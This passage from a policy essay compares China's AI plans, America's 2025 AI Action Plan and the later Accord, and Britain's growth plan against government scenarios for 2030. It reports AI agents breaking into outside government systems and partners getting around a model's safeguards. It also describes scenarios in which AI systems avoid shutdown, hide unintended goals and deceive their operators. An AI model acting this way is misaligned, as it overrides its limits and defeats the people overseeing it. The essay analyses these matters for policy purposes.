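Bareis and Katzenbach read the plan as a vision of a society that the state can monitor and adjust, but the State Council also used it to warn of job losses, invasions of privacy and challenges to international norms. It wanted AI to remain "safe, reliable, and controllable", and asked for research on legal responsibility, tests for AI products and a system for tracing who was accountable. By 2025 China was to have an initial set of AI laws and ethical norms and the ability to assess and control AI's security. Unlike the industrial goals, these measures had no numerical targets.

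The government has partly met that goal. It has made rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and audio, and generative AI, and has drawn up nearly 200 key standards, according to Yan's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). But China still had no national law devoted to AI in November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but dropped it from the 2025 plan and promised only to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI.

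In August 2025 the State Council launched "AI Plus", a policy for spreading AI through the economy, public services and government. Like the 2017 plan, it has a vision and dated targets, but the targets are now for how widely AI is used. It aims for adoption of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Safety is the last of the policy's eight supporting measures.

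The best Chinese evidence for crowding out is that a general AI law dropped off the agenda in the same year that the government set ambitious targets for adoption, but this is suggestive at most. Regulators had already covered many uses of AI with narrower rules, which made a general law less urgent, and DeepSeek's success may have made officials reluctant to burden companies regardless of the government's vision for AI. The rules and standards also suggest that work on risk was growing, though from a very low base.

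Official language on risk became much stronger in 2026. In July President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response (Chen 2026, *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*). Later in the year the government released version 3.0 of its AI safety framework, with a warning that AI might begin to accelerate its own development. But Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing also dismissed some foreign warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back.

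On 3 November the planning agency announced that China would speed up a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (Zhou, 2026) reports that companies will have to disclose risks and report safety incidents and vulnerabilities. They will also get transition periods and "regulatory sandboxes", where they can test products under relaxed rules, with plans for limiting the damage if a test goes wrong. The agency promised to monitor job losses more closely and improve social insurance. At the same press conference, its officials predicted that China's emerging pillar industries would double their output to more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030.

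Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the global governance of AI. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid and self-reinforcing increase in AI's abilities, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, and adds that some may take it for the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

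The warning is one sentence in a long essay that is mostly about cooperation between countries and the needs of poorer ones. Qing Yuan also asks governments to leave industry room to experiment, and never asks for a slower pace. But the sentence was probably deliberate, because the journal's website kept it in a shortened version published on 27 November, while cutting the passage about room for industry.

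In China, enthusiasm for AI has not silenced talk of its dangers. Officials spoke most plainly about losing control of AI in the year when the country's AI industry was larger than the State Council had hoped for by 2030. One likely reason is that the danger had become easier to see. The ifeng report describes the November announcement alongside a run of incidents, including one in which an OpenAI model broke into another company's servers during a test. A better sign of priorities than officials' statements will be whether the AI law passes, and how much of the money for computing networks and AI Plus goes to testing and monitoring the systems they support.

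## America's AI Action Plan of 2025

On 23 July 2025, eight years after China's State Council set out to lead the world in AI, the White House announced the same ambition in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan's three signatories were Michael Kratsios, who had promised to remove barriers to AI during Trump's first term; David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, a White House adviser, as the main drafter.

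Unlike the Chinese planners, the three officials set no target for the size of the industry and give no total budget. They are much more specific about the benefits they expect. They write that winning the race "will usher in a new golden age of human flourishing", with an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. They expect Americans to use AI to find new materials, make new drugs and read ancient scrolls once thought unreadable. They also expect workers to benefit, because AI will complement their work and not replace it.

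The recommendations come in three groups, which the officials call pillars:

1. **Innovation.** Agencies should remove rules that slow AI down and take a state's AI laws into account when they hand out money. They should also support open models, use AI themselves and help workers retrain.
2. **Infrastructure.** The government should speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants, and open federal land to data centres.
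3. **Diplomacy and security.** The country should sell allies a full package of American chips, models and software, tighten export controls on chips, and resist Chinese influence in international bodies.

Trump signed three executive orders the same day. One set up the export programme and another sped up permits for data centres. The third, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", concerned ideological bias in the models that agencies use.

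### One future and one rival

The plan is a normative vision by the test for classifying documents, because the officials chose one future and named an agency to carry out most of the steps. Their stated aim is to achieve "the President's vision of global AI dominance". The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a review by a Washington think tank, approves of this approach, praising the plan for not being an "exercise in vague future modelling".

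The only other future America's AI Action Plan mentions is defeat, when it calls the opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose". It does not describe what losing would look like, or a world in which several countries have equally good AI. It compares the contest to the space race, which had the clear goal of landing on the Moon, but never defines what would count as winning the AI race.

The vision also depends on the prediction that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and collect the economic and military benefits. The Action Plan offers no evidence for this. A reader could agree with much of the rest of the plan but doubt this prediction, for instance because countries can buy American chips and still write their own rules.

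America's AI Action Plan mentions scenarios once, when it recommends that the Department of Labor set up a research hub that would, among other things, "conduct scenario planning for a range of potential AI impact levels" on jobs. It also recommends rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. It therefore treats the effect on employment as uncertain in its recommendations, although it states in the introduction that AI will not replace workers.

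### What Trump had decided before July

The biggest choice behind the plan was six months old when it came out.

| Date (2025) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20 January | Trump repeals President Biden's 2023 order on AI |
| 23 January | Trump orders officials to write a plan within 180 days |
| 6 February | The White House opens a public consultation |
| 11 February | Vice President Vance speaks at the AI summit in Paris |
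| April | The energy department identifies 16 federal sites that could host data centres; Trump signs orders on AI education and skilled trades |
| 23 July | The White House releases the plan, and Trump signs three more orders |

Biden's order emphasised coordination across government, safeguards against harm and the government's own expertise, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025). It also required the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July, called Biden's actions "dangerous" and quoted Vance's warning in Paris that heavy regulation would favour established companies and "mean paralyzing one of the most promising technologies". Vance gave that speech three weeks after Trump repealed the order, so it cannot have prompted the repeal, though it may have expressed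 what Trump's team already thought.

Even the libertarian Reason Foundation, which shares the administration's dislike of regulation, considered the plan mostly a consolidation of orders that Trump had issued since January (*A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'*, 2025).

The consultation came too late to affect the repeal, but it could still shape the plan's details. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), an advocacy group, asked for "carefully targeted regulation" to protect the public. OpenAI wanted relief from state AI laws and the freedom to train models on copyrighted work. Anthropic wanted the government to keep testing models for national security risks, tighten chip export controls and allow for a large expansion of electricity supply. Officials included testing, export controls and power in the plan, granted part of the request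 on state laws and left out copyright. The companies probably had little influence on much of this, because Trump had wanted more power plants and data centres since January.

A plan can legitimate only choices made before it, and the most important ones were. But the executive order of 23 January already contained a vision, since in it Trump asked for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). The Republican Party had also promised the repeal in its 2024 election platform. So the party's vision came before the decision, and the plan justified both at greater length. Newly elected governments normally work in this sequence, and it would be odd to call every plan that follows a campaign promise a cover for it.

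Some of the plan was new, including the export programme. Legitimation in the full sense also requires that the plan persuaded people, and the dates cannot show whether it did.

The plan did not bind the administration either. In July the officials wrote that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" on AI. In December Trump ordered a review to identify state AI laws that the administration might challenge, and in January 2026 the justice department created a task force whose only job is to challenge such laws in court. This fits badly with Van Lente's account of promises that become requirements, because the government dropped the restraint it had promised and continued in the direction it already preferred.

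### Risk in the plan

The plan's vision does not seem to have crowded out thinking about risk in its recommendations. The Wilson Center counts 103 recommendations. In AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a plain-text copy of the document, 23 of them, more than a fifth, come under headings about interpretability, evaluation, security, incident response or biosecurity.

| Area | What officials recommended |
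| --- | --- |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | DARPA, the military's research agency, should lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness |
| Evaluation | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the commerce department, should test frontier models for national security risks together with their developers |
| Cyber risk | The homeland security department should set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure share information about AI threats |
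| Biosecurity | Federally funded laboratories should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers |

The Action Plan justifies most of this as helping America in the AI race. It calls for interpretability research because nobody can safely use an unpredictable model in defence. It calls for tests of American models partly because America leads, so the dangers in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what its adversaries will soon have. The argument that the leading country sees new dangers first is also the administration's best answer to the charge that it neglected safety.

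America's AI Action Plan gave less attention to other harms. It called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's AI risk guidelines, and for reviewing consumer-protection cases that might burden AI companies. This was a deliberate political choice rather than a case of crowding out. The reporting rule for developers had already ended in January, when Trump revoked Biden's order.

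America's AI Action Plan barely addresses the possibility that a model might act against its developer's wishes. Its introduction mentions misuse, theft and "emerging and unforeseen risks". It lists research on AI control but includes no plan for a case in which a company's own model breaks into someone else's computers.

### What agencies did with the recommendations

The Wilson Center checked the public record up to 27 August 2026 and found that agencies had produced what was asked for on seven recommendations, partly carried out 54, and had work in progress on nine. It could verify nothing on the other 33, though agencies may still have acted on them, since some security work is secret. It also found that agencies had done best where issuing a document was enough. For example, they had approved data centre projects for faster permits, but there was no evidence yet of shorter permitting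 times or completed data centres.

Evaluation was among the more active areas. CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. With Britain's AI Security Institute, it also published a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of a third, Kimi K3. In early 2026 the White House put CAISI in charge of standards for AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies*. But the Wilson Center could not tell whether other agencies used the evaluations in any decision. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job and gave no reason, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026).

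Progress on biosecurity was weaker. The Biden administration's 2024 screening rules still applied, but the Wilson Center found no government-wide replacement with the tougher enforcement the officials had wanted, and no system for suppliers to warn one another about suspicious customers.

The review lists $380 million from the National Science Foundation for automated laboratories, about $1.9 billion on offer for the power grid and roughly $50 million for retraining, but gives no figure for interpretability or biosecurity. This is weak evidence that other priorities crowded out safety work, because power lines cost far more than safety tests and the review gives no earlier budget for comparison.

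### Why the government returned to risk

In February 2026, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) still described the shift in conversation "from safety to opportunity", which Vance had sought in Paris, as an achievement. He also said that the future is "something to be built, not awaited".

In March, Anthropic's leaders told the White House that their new model, Mythos, was an "unstoppable weapon", according to people involved in the discussions cited by the Wilson Center. In June, the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to the model after some of Anthropic's partners found ways around its safeguards, a stricter measure than anything in the plan. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised crackdown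 worse than anything Biden had proposed.

Trump also signed an executive order on 2 June. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes it as a way to advance innovation, strengthen cybersecurity and keep America in the lead. The order led to a voluntary and confidential process for reviewing frontier models. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), critics of the secrecy asked Trump to publish the terms. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that in August members of Congress were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy.

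Over the summer, AI agents from American companies broke into outside systems. The trade publication Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had reached data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack the education department's website. By mid-September senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

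Trump's public position had not changed. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* (2026) reports that he dismissed warnings about AI that month. Johnson's *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (2026) reports that he and his officials responded to the hacks by warning of Chinese dominance. A week later, he hosted the heads of the AI companies to sign a safety agreement.

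The break-ins are the most likely reason for the change. Officials had kept the same vision of dominance throughout, so that cannot explain why they turned to safeguards that summer. In 2026, Chinese officials also began to speak more strongly about losing control of AI, despite having a different plan and political system. The companies' complaints about improvised restrictions probably mattered too, because agreed controls would be easier for them to plan around.

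### The Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", although legal definitions did not change (Dickey, *AI by any other name*). The one-page Accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and leaves room for later laws (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

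The signatories gave no dates until 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company then promised:

| Promise | Due by |
| --- | --- |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
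| Bring in an auditor from outside the company | End of 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the Accord | End of January 2027 |

The controls are meant to address the kind of incident that the plan had not covered. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, they should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". But the promises are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no date by which to finish, so a company could meet all five deadlines before an auditor had examined any of its models.

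This choice of method follows the 2025 vision more closely than the renewed focus on risk does. At the signing, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. He had made a similar argument in Paris. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) goes further and argues that once the administration has made American primacy a matter of national security, it can treat any slowdown as a strategic danger. That matches how officials cited China in September, but not their June decision to limit the use of Mythos, a leading American model, for security reasons.

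The administration has a reasonable case for starting with promises. Congress would have taken months to pass a law, if it passed one at all, and the companies already had the staff and access to begin work. The case is weaker because the same companies had failed to prevent the break-ins. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

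People close to the Accord disagree about how much it settles. Sacks wrote that Trump's leadership had led the companies to start "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's best-known advocate for slowing frontier development, signed it but called it only "a start". By 4 December, Trump sounded a little more cautious, saying that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

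## Britain's growth plan and its five scenarios for 2030

America's AI Action Plan mentions scenario planning once, as a task for a research hub on jobs. British officials have written two full sets of scenarios for AI in 2030, and the British government has published a growth plan that aims at one preferred future. The government therefore had the means to check how its plan would fare in other futures.

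### Fifty recommendations for growth

Labour won the July 2024 general election, and that month the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, commissioned the plan from Matt Clifford. Clifford was a tech entrepreneur who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state funder of ambitious research. Kyle announced the finished plan and the government's response on 13 January 2025, in a statement recorded in UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025).

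The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) contains 50 recommendations to government. A law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan*, lists its three goals:

1. "Invest in the foundations of AI", such as computing power, data and skills. Clifford wanted the state's research computing capacity to grow at least twentyfold by 2030, and "AI Growth Zones" where data centres would get planning permission and electricity faster.
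2. "Push hard on cross-economy AI adoption". Public bodies would look for promising uses, try them out and spread the ones that worked, according to TechRepublic's *UK’s New AI Action Plan*.
3. "Position the UK to be an AI maker, not an AI taker". A new unit, UK Sovereign AI, would work with companies to maximise the country's stake in frontier AI.

The plan is a normative vision that assumes wider use of AI will make the country richer. Computer Weekly's *The AI Opportunities Action Plan is recommended reading* quotes Clifford's advice that government should "absorb some risk in the context of uncertainty". He treated uncertainty as a reason to act boldly, whereas people who write scenarios usually treat it as a reason to prepare for several outcomes.

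Deloitte's *The AI Opportunities Action Plan* lists the plan's four principles, one of which is that Britain should be on the side of innovators. The plan gives less space to safety. TechRepublic found few references to it in the recommendations on foundations, mainly to continued support for the AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests frontier models, and to work on tools for checking AI systems.

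The last Conservative government was widely rumoured to be considering a law on frontier models towards the end of its term, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025). Labour's 2024 manifesto then promised binding rules for the few companies with the most powerful models, but ministers had not introduced a bill when they accepted Clifford's plan. This delay is consistent with the claim that visions crowd out work on risk, though the bill might have been just as late without the plan.

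Deloitte reports that ministers agreed to carry out all 50 recommendations, while A&O Shearman says they "generally accepted" them. The UK government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) on the same day as the advice, so ministers had settled their position before the public saw either document. This makes it hard to tell which policies Clifford persuaded them to adopt and which they already wanted. A&O Shearman notes that not everything in the plan was new.

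On launch day ministers also announced that three companies, Vantage Data Centres, Nscale and Kyndryl, would invest £14 billion, and they named Culham in Oxfordshire as the first growth zone. The June 2025 spending review set aside £2 billion to carry out the plan, and ministers later chose zones in north-east England and Wales. The £2 billion is better evidence that the plan influenced spending, because the Treasury allocated it for that purpose after the launch. The three companies must have decided to invest before launch day, although they may have known what was coming. All these sums are promises, and technology companies were planning data centres in many other countries at the time.

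### When the scenarios came out

The Government Office for Science, which works under the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote the scenarios. Its first set has several dates attached.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 25 October 2023 | The government publishes a short version for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and promises the full report "shortly" |
| January 2024 | Date on the cover of the full report |
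| 13 January 2025 | Ministers publish the growth plan |
| 28 April 2025 | The full report appears online, as an annex to the 2023 papers |
| 15 June 2026 | The office publishes an updated set |

The update adds to the confusion by dating the earlier report to April 2025 in its foreword and April 2024 on its contents page. The UK government's publication history (2023) resolves this, showing that the public waited 18 months for the full report. The July 2024 election explains only part of the delay, because the report had already been ready for months.

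Officials had the full report when the growth plan came out, but outsiders could not have used it to examine the plan. The short narratives had been public for more than a year, and Clifford very probably knew of them, since he had helped prepare the Bletchley summit as the prime minister's representative.

### From 32 futures to five

For *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts from universities, companies and government. It began with 27 uncertain factors, grouped them into five critical uncertainties, and described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each uncertainty.

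| Critical uncertainty | One extreme in 2030 | The other extreme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | AI improves gradually and works under human oversight | An early form of artificial general intelligence improves itself and sets its own goals |
| Ownership, access and constraints | A few big companies control AI, and chips and data are scarce | Start-ups and open-source developers thrive, and chips and data are plentiful |
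| Safety | Safety measures keep pace with AI | AI outruns safety measures and runs some critical systems anyway |
| Level and distribution of use | People use AI in much of daily life and feel positive about it | People use AI less and feel negative about it |
| Geopolitical context | Countries share resources and align their rules | Countries withhold resources and their rules diverge |

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. To narrow these down, the analysts compared each outcome with every outcome of the other uncertainties, 40 pairs in all, and looked for pairs that made little sense together. Ruling out one pair removes eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still go either way. For example, if the analysts decided that AI could not become part of daily life while barely improving, they would drop all eight futures that combine low capability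 with high use.

These checks left 13 combinations. Experts voted on them, and the office kept the five that it considered diverse and interesting enough. It then replaced the simple extremes with scores from 1 to 5 and wrote a story for each future:

- **Unpredictable Advanced AI**: open-source developers release powerful agents, and criminals and careless users do serious damage with them.
- **AI Disrupts the Workforce**: narrow but capable systems replace workers in some industries, which causes a public backlash.
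- **AI "Wild West"**: many companies and states run moderately capable systems, and the authorities cannot keep up with fraud and other misuse.
- **Advanced AI on a Knife Edge**: a company releases what it calls artificial general intelligence, and evaluators cannot tell whether it is hiding something from them.
- **AI Disappoints**: progress is slow and investors move on.

The Government Office for Science used five uncertainties instead of the usual two, which gave it less scope to decide the result through its choice of axes, but its choice of combinations still mattered. In the scores it published for the first set, no future gets more than 3 out of 5 for global cooperation. The office then concluded that stronger international collaboration would be a "low regret" policy, because problems had been harder to manage without it. The five scenarios are weak evidence for this advice, since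 none shows a highly cooperative world for comparison, though the advice may still be good.

### No likelihoods and no British policy

The office gives no likelihood for any scenario because, in its view, calculating probabilities cannot remove uncertainty this deep, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. Leaving probabilities out also stops officials from preparing only for the future they find most likely. But it gives a department with a limited budget no help in deciding how much to spend on preparing for an extreme case.

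The Government Office for Science does make some predictions, however. In its updated set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), it expects the market for frontier AI to "remain highly concentrated toward 2030". Yet in one of the five new scenarios, many companies and countries compete at the frontier. Anyone who accepts the finding about concentration has reason to think that scenario less likely than the others. The office asks readers not to treat its findings as predictions, but "is expected to" is hard to read any other way.

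The scenarios also leave out any new policy by the British government, a design the office calls "policy off". This lets officials use them to see what difference a new British law would make. The office admits that it is implausible for a government to do nothing until 2030.

This design made the first set gloomy. Most of the experts thought that a good outcome would require government action, so the office left out largely favourable futures. It described a good outcome in a separate "vision of a positive AI future", with faster growth, personalised teaching and medical advances. AI-generated pictures accompanied the text, one of them meant to show a booming stock market. This vision is a short normative section in an exploratory report, and the office wrote little about how to achieve it, leaving that to readers.

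The office suggests ways for officials to use the scenarios. They can work backwards from the 2030 they want, which is called backcasting. They can test a policy against each scenario by asking what would help or hinder it, whether it would count as a success in 2030, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change now. They can also imagine a shock, such as the failure of a safety check that everyone had relied on. The office acknowledges that people disagree about what the best future is, including how fast AI should develop, but the government had already chosen fast development in its growth plan.

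### What 32 members of the public preferred

For the first set, the office commissioned the research company Thinks to find out how the public felt about the five futures. Thinks recruited 32 people with varied backgrounds and opinions of AI in three places. Each attended one workshop in person and one online. They ranked safety, capability, use and constraints such as regulation, discussed the five scenarios, and then said what government, companies and others should do.

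They wanted AI to be useful, but agreed that safety mattered most and that safety measures should come before new capabilities. They thought large job losses were inevitable and favoured using the profits from AI to retrain people. They liked the AI Disappoints scenario best because, as one of them put it, "society is still here, and jobs are still here".

The AI Disappoints scenario would be a failure for the growth plan, since few businesses use AI much and productivity hardly rises. Ministers can reasonably reply that 32 people don't represent the country. The participants had also just read five stories written to bring out problems, although they had voiced more worry than excitement before reading them. The office said the exercise was smaller and quicker than it should have been, and its experts called for large-scale public discussion. For the 2026 update, the office reports workshops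 with officials and expert reviews, but no new public workshops.

### The 2026 update

The office kept the method and most of the uncertainties, but it made the effect on jobs a sixth uncertainty, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how many lose their jobs to it. It rewrote all the scenarios; four are successors to old ones, and the fifth, Augmented Growth, is new. The office scored each scenario from 1 to 5, where 1 and 5 are the limits of what it considers plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means much better AI than in 2026.

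| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 for lack of computing power and good data. AI writes nearly all code, but people are still better at open-ended work. A fall in the market that year slows British growth for a time but doesn't cause a recession. Populist parties campaign against AI.

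Progress also slows in Open Frontier, because conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Models that anyone can download nearly match the best ones, and Chinese systems become the standard in most countries outside America and Europe. AI is cheap and useful, but attackers generally outpace defenders. Even with slower progress, operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and avoid being shut down.

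Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score. In both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people keep overseeing the work, employers use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff, and real wages rise. Accidents earlier in the decade have pushed developers to make AI safer and allied governments to agree on standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market and most firms automate the jobs that can be done remotely. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and lost spending almost cancels out the gains from AI. The scenarios differ in what employers, companies and governments do with similar technology, which should interest ministers more than any forecast of AI's abilities.

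In the Take-Off scenario, AI has been doing much of its own research, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at almost everything. A partnership between the US government and American companies controls the best system, with China close behind. During training, that system acquired hidden goals that no one intended, including resisting human control. The people in charge dismiss the warning signs because they are in a race, and they let the AI run critical systems.

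The office sorts the five into futures where progress has slowed, continued or taken off, compared with current trends. Its own figures make the middle group look cautious. It reports that in March 2024 leading models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person up to about 4 minutes. By February 2026 the figure was 12 hours, a doubling roughly every three months. An annex gives a slower estimate, a doubling every seven months. Even at that rate, models would manage a month of human work in 2028, whereas in the "continued" scenarios they manage tasks of a month or longer in 2030. The office warns that this measure is a poor guide to messier kinds of work, so the scenarios may still turn out to be right, but the middle group may not simply extend the trend.

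The set also omits a future that officials would find useful. The only scenario with a 5 for capability has a 1 for security, so none shows AI that surpasses experts and stays under control. In the first set, Knife Edge scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety, and its central problem was that nobody could be sure the system was safe. The office merged that story into Take-Off, where readers know that the system is deceiving its operators. Ministers are more likely to face mixed evidence, as in the earlier version.

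The "policy off" rule does not hold completely either. In Augmented Growth, the allies that have agreed on safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that Britain belongs to. The most attractive of the five futures thus seems to include a British policy, and officials who use it to test a proposal for international standards would be assuming part of what they are trying to test.

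### From "Safety" to "Security"

In February 2025, a month after the growth plan, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The institute then helped to write the 2026 scenarios, in which the uncertainty called "Safety" became "Security". The office says it changed several titles to make their context clearer, but it missed "Safety" in an explanation of the scores and in an annex.

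The content changed as well. In the first set, safe models reflected widely accepted social values, and unsafe ones could make biased decisions. In the new set, secure systems act as intended, stay within human control and are misused less. Reducing bias was at the top of the first report's list of low-regret policies, but bias does not appear in the new definition of security or the new key findings. The change matches the institute's new remit, although the office does not say the remit was the reason.

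The office's concerns still extend beyond criminals and hostile states. "Security" also covers whether AI systems pursue their operators' goals, and whether people can control them and understand their reasoning. The office treats loss of control more seriously than before. In its October 2023 paper the UK government wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from advanced AI, and added that many experts thought the risk very unlikely. By 2026 the office listed among its main findings that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention".

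The words "without government intervention" amount to a recommendation, even though the office labels the report "not a statement of policy" and says its findings prescribe no policy. The scenarios alone cannot support those words, because they all exclude new British policy and so cannot show what it would prevent. The American government does intervene in several of them, and in Take-Off its control of the technology is part of the problem. The finding rests on the research and expert opinion behind the scenarios, and that evidence was getting stronger. Within months of the update, AI agents from American companies had broken into outside systems.

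Acatech advises writers of technology futures to disclose the interests behind them, and that advice applies here too. The office names its reviewers, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and academics and researchers on AI risk. It does not say what they disagreed about or whose comments led to which changes.

### Who has used the scenarios

The office says that departments have used the scenarios widely and often ask for them. Thirteen government bodies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops for the update. Their attendance shows interest in the scenarios, but not that they used them.

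The best evidence comes from a case study by officials at the Department of Health and Social Care. They extended three of the scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, further into the future and asked how the health and care system would cope in each. They interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry, and revised the scenarios in response.

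The officials also adapted the framework to their own concerns. They treated highly capable AI as a certainty and asked how Britain would deploy and benefit from it. That choice is defensible given how fast AI was improving in 2026, but it meant setting aside the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios. A health service that counts on savings from AI would want to know what happens if those savings come late. The officials also redefined "security" as whether rules could manage risk without harming competitiveness, so the stress test itself reflected a concern with growth.

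The case study describes the method but does not mention any policy that the department changed as a result. It confirms that one department used the scenarios seriously, but does not show whether they affected a decision.

### Testing the growth plan

The office's 2026 report discusses the American AI Action Plan but not the British growth plan. Neither the office nor ministers appear to have published a test of the British plan against either set of scenarios, though officials may have done one privately. A rough test is possible by comparing Clifford's goals with what happens in each of the update's scenarios.

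| Scenario | What would favour the plan | What would go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | Organisations have more time to adapt | Businesses use AI cautiously, so growth barely rises, and investment falls in 2028 |
| Open Frontier | Cheap open models help businesses and reduce dependence on America | Frontier companies lose value, so a British stake in them does too, and cyber-attacks multiply |
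| Augmented Growth | The economy booms and public services improve | Shortages of electricity and computing power hold some organisations back |
| Transformation Economy | Adoption reaches the top of the scale | Unemployment rises, profits go abroad and growth falls |
| Take-Off | The economy grows very fast | Critical systems depend on an AI that is working against its operators |

Transformation Economy is the hardest case for the plan, because Britain adopts AI more fully there than in any other scenario and still ends up with lower growth. It also lends some support to Clifford's other goals, because the trouble comes partly from Britain owning little of the AI industry and from expensive energy and slow planning, which force British firms to rely on computing in the rest of Europe. That reliance is the sort of problem that growth zones are meant to solve. A minister who took this scenario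 seriously might put more of the £2 billion into Clifford's other goals and less into spreading AI quickly, and would want a plan for the people who lost their jobs.

The Take-Off scenario suggests a different change, because fast adoption is part of the danger there, since it gives an untrustworthy system control over things that matter. The government could still encourage AI in most offices but require stronger proof that it can be controlled before anyone connects it to the power grid or the payment system. That rule would be a small burden in Slow Burn, where few organisations give AI much autonomy anyway.

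Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, wrote in the update's foreword that she wants the scenarios to become a shared baseline for long-term planning across government. The growth plan would be an obvious place to start, since ministers are still spending money on it and could change how they spend the rest.

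## The OECD's four trajectories and their use in risk assessment

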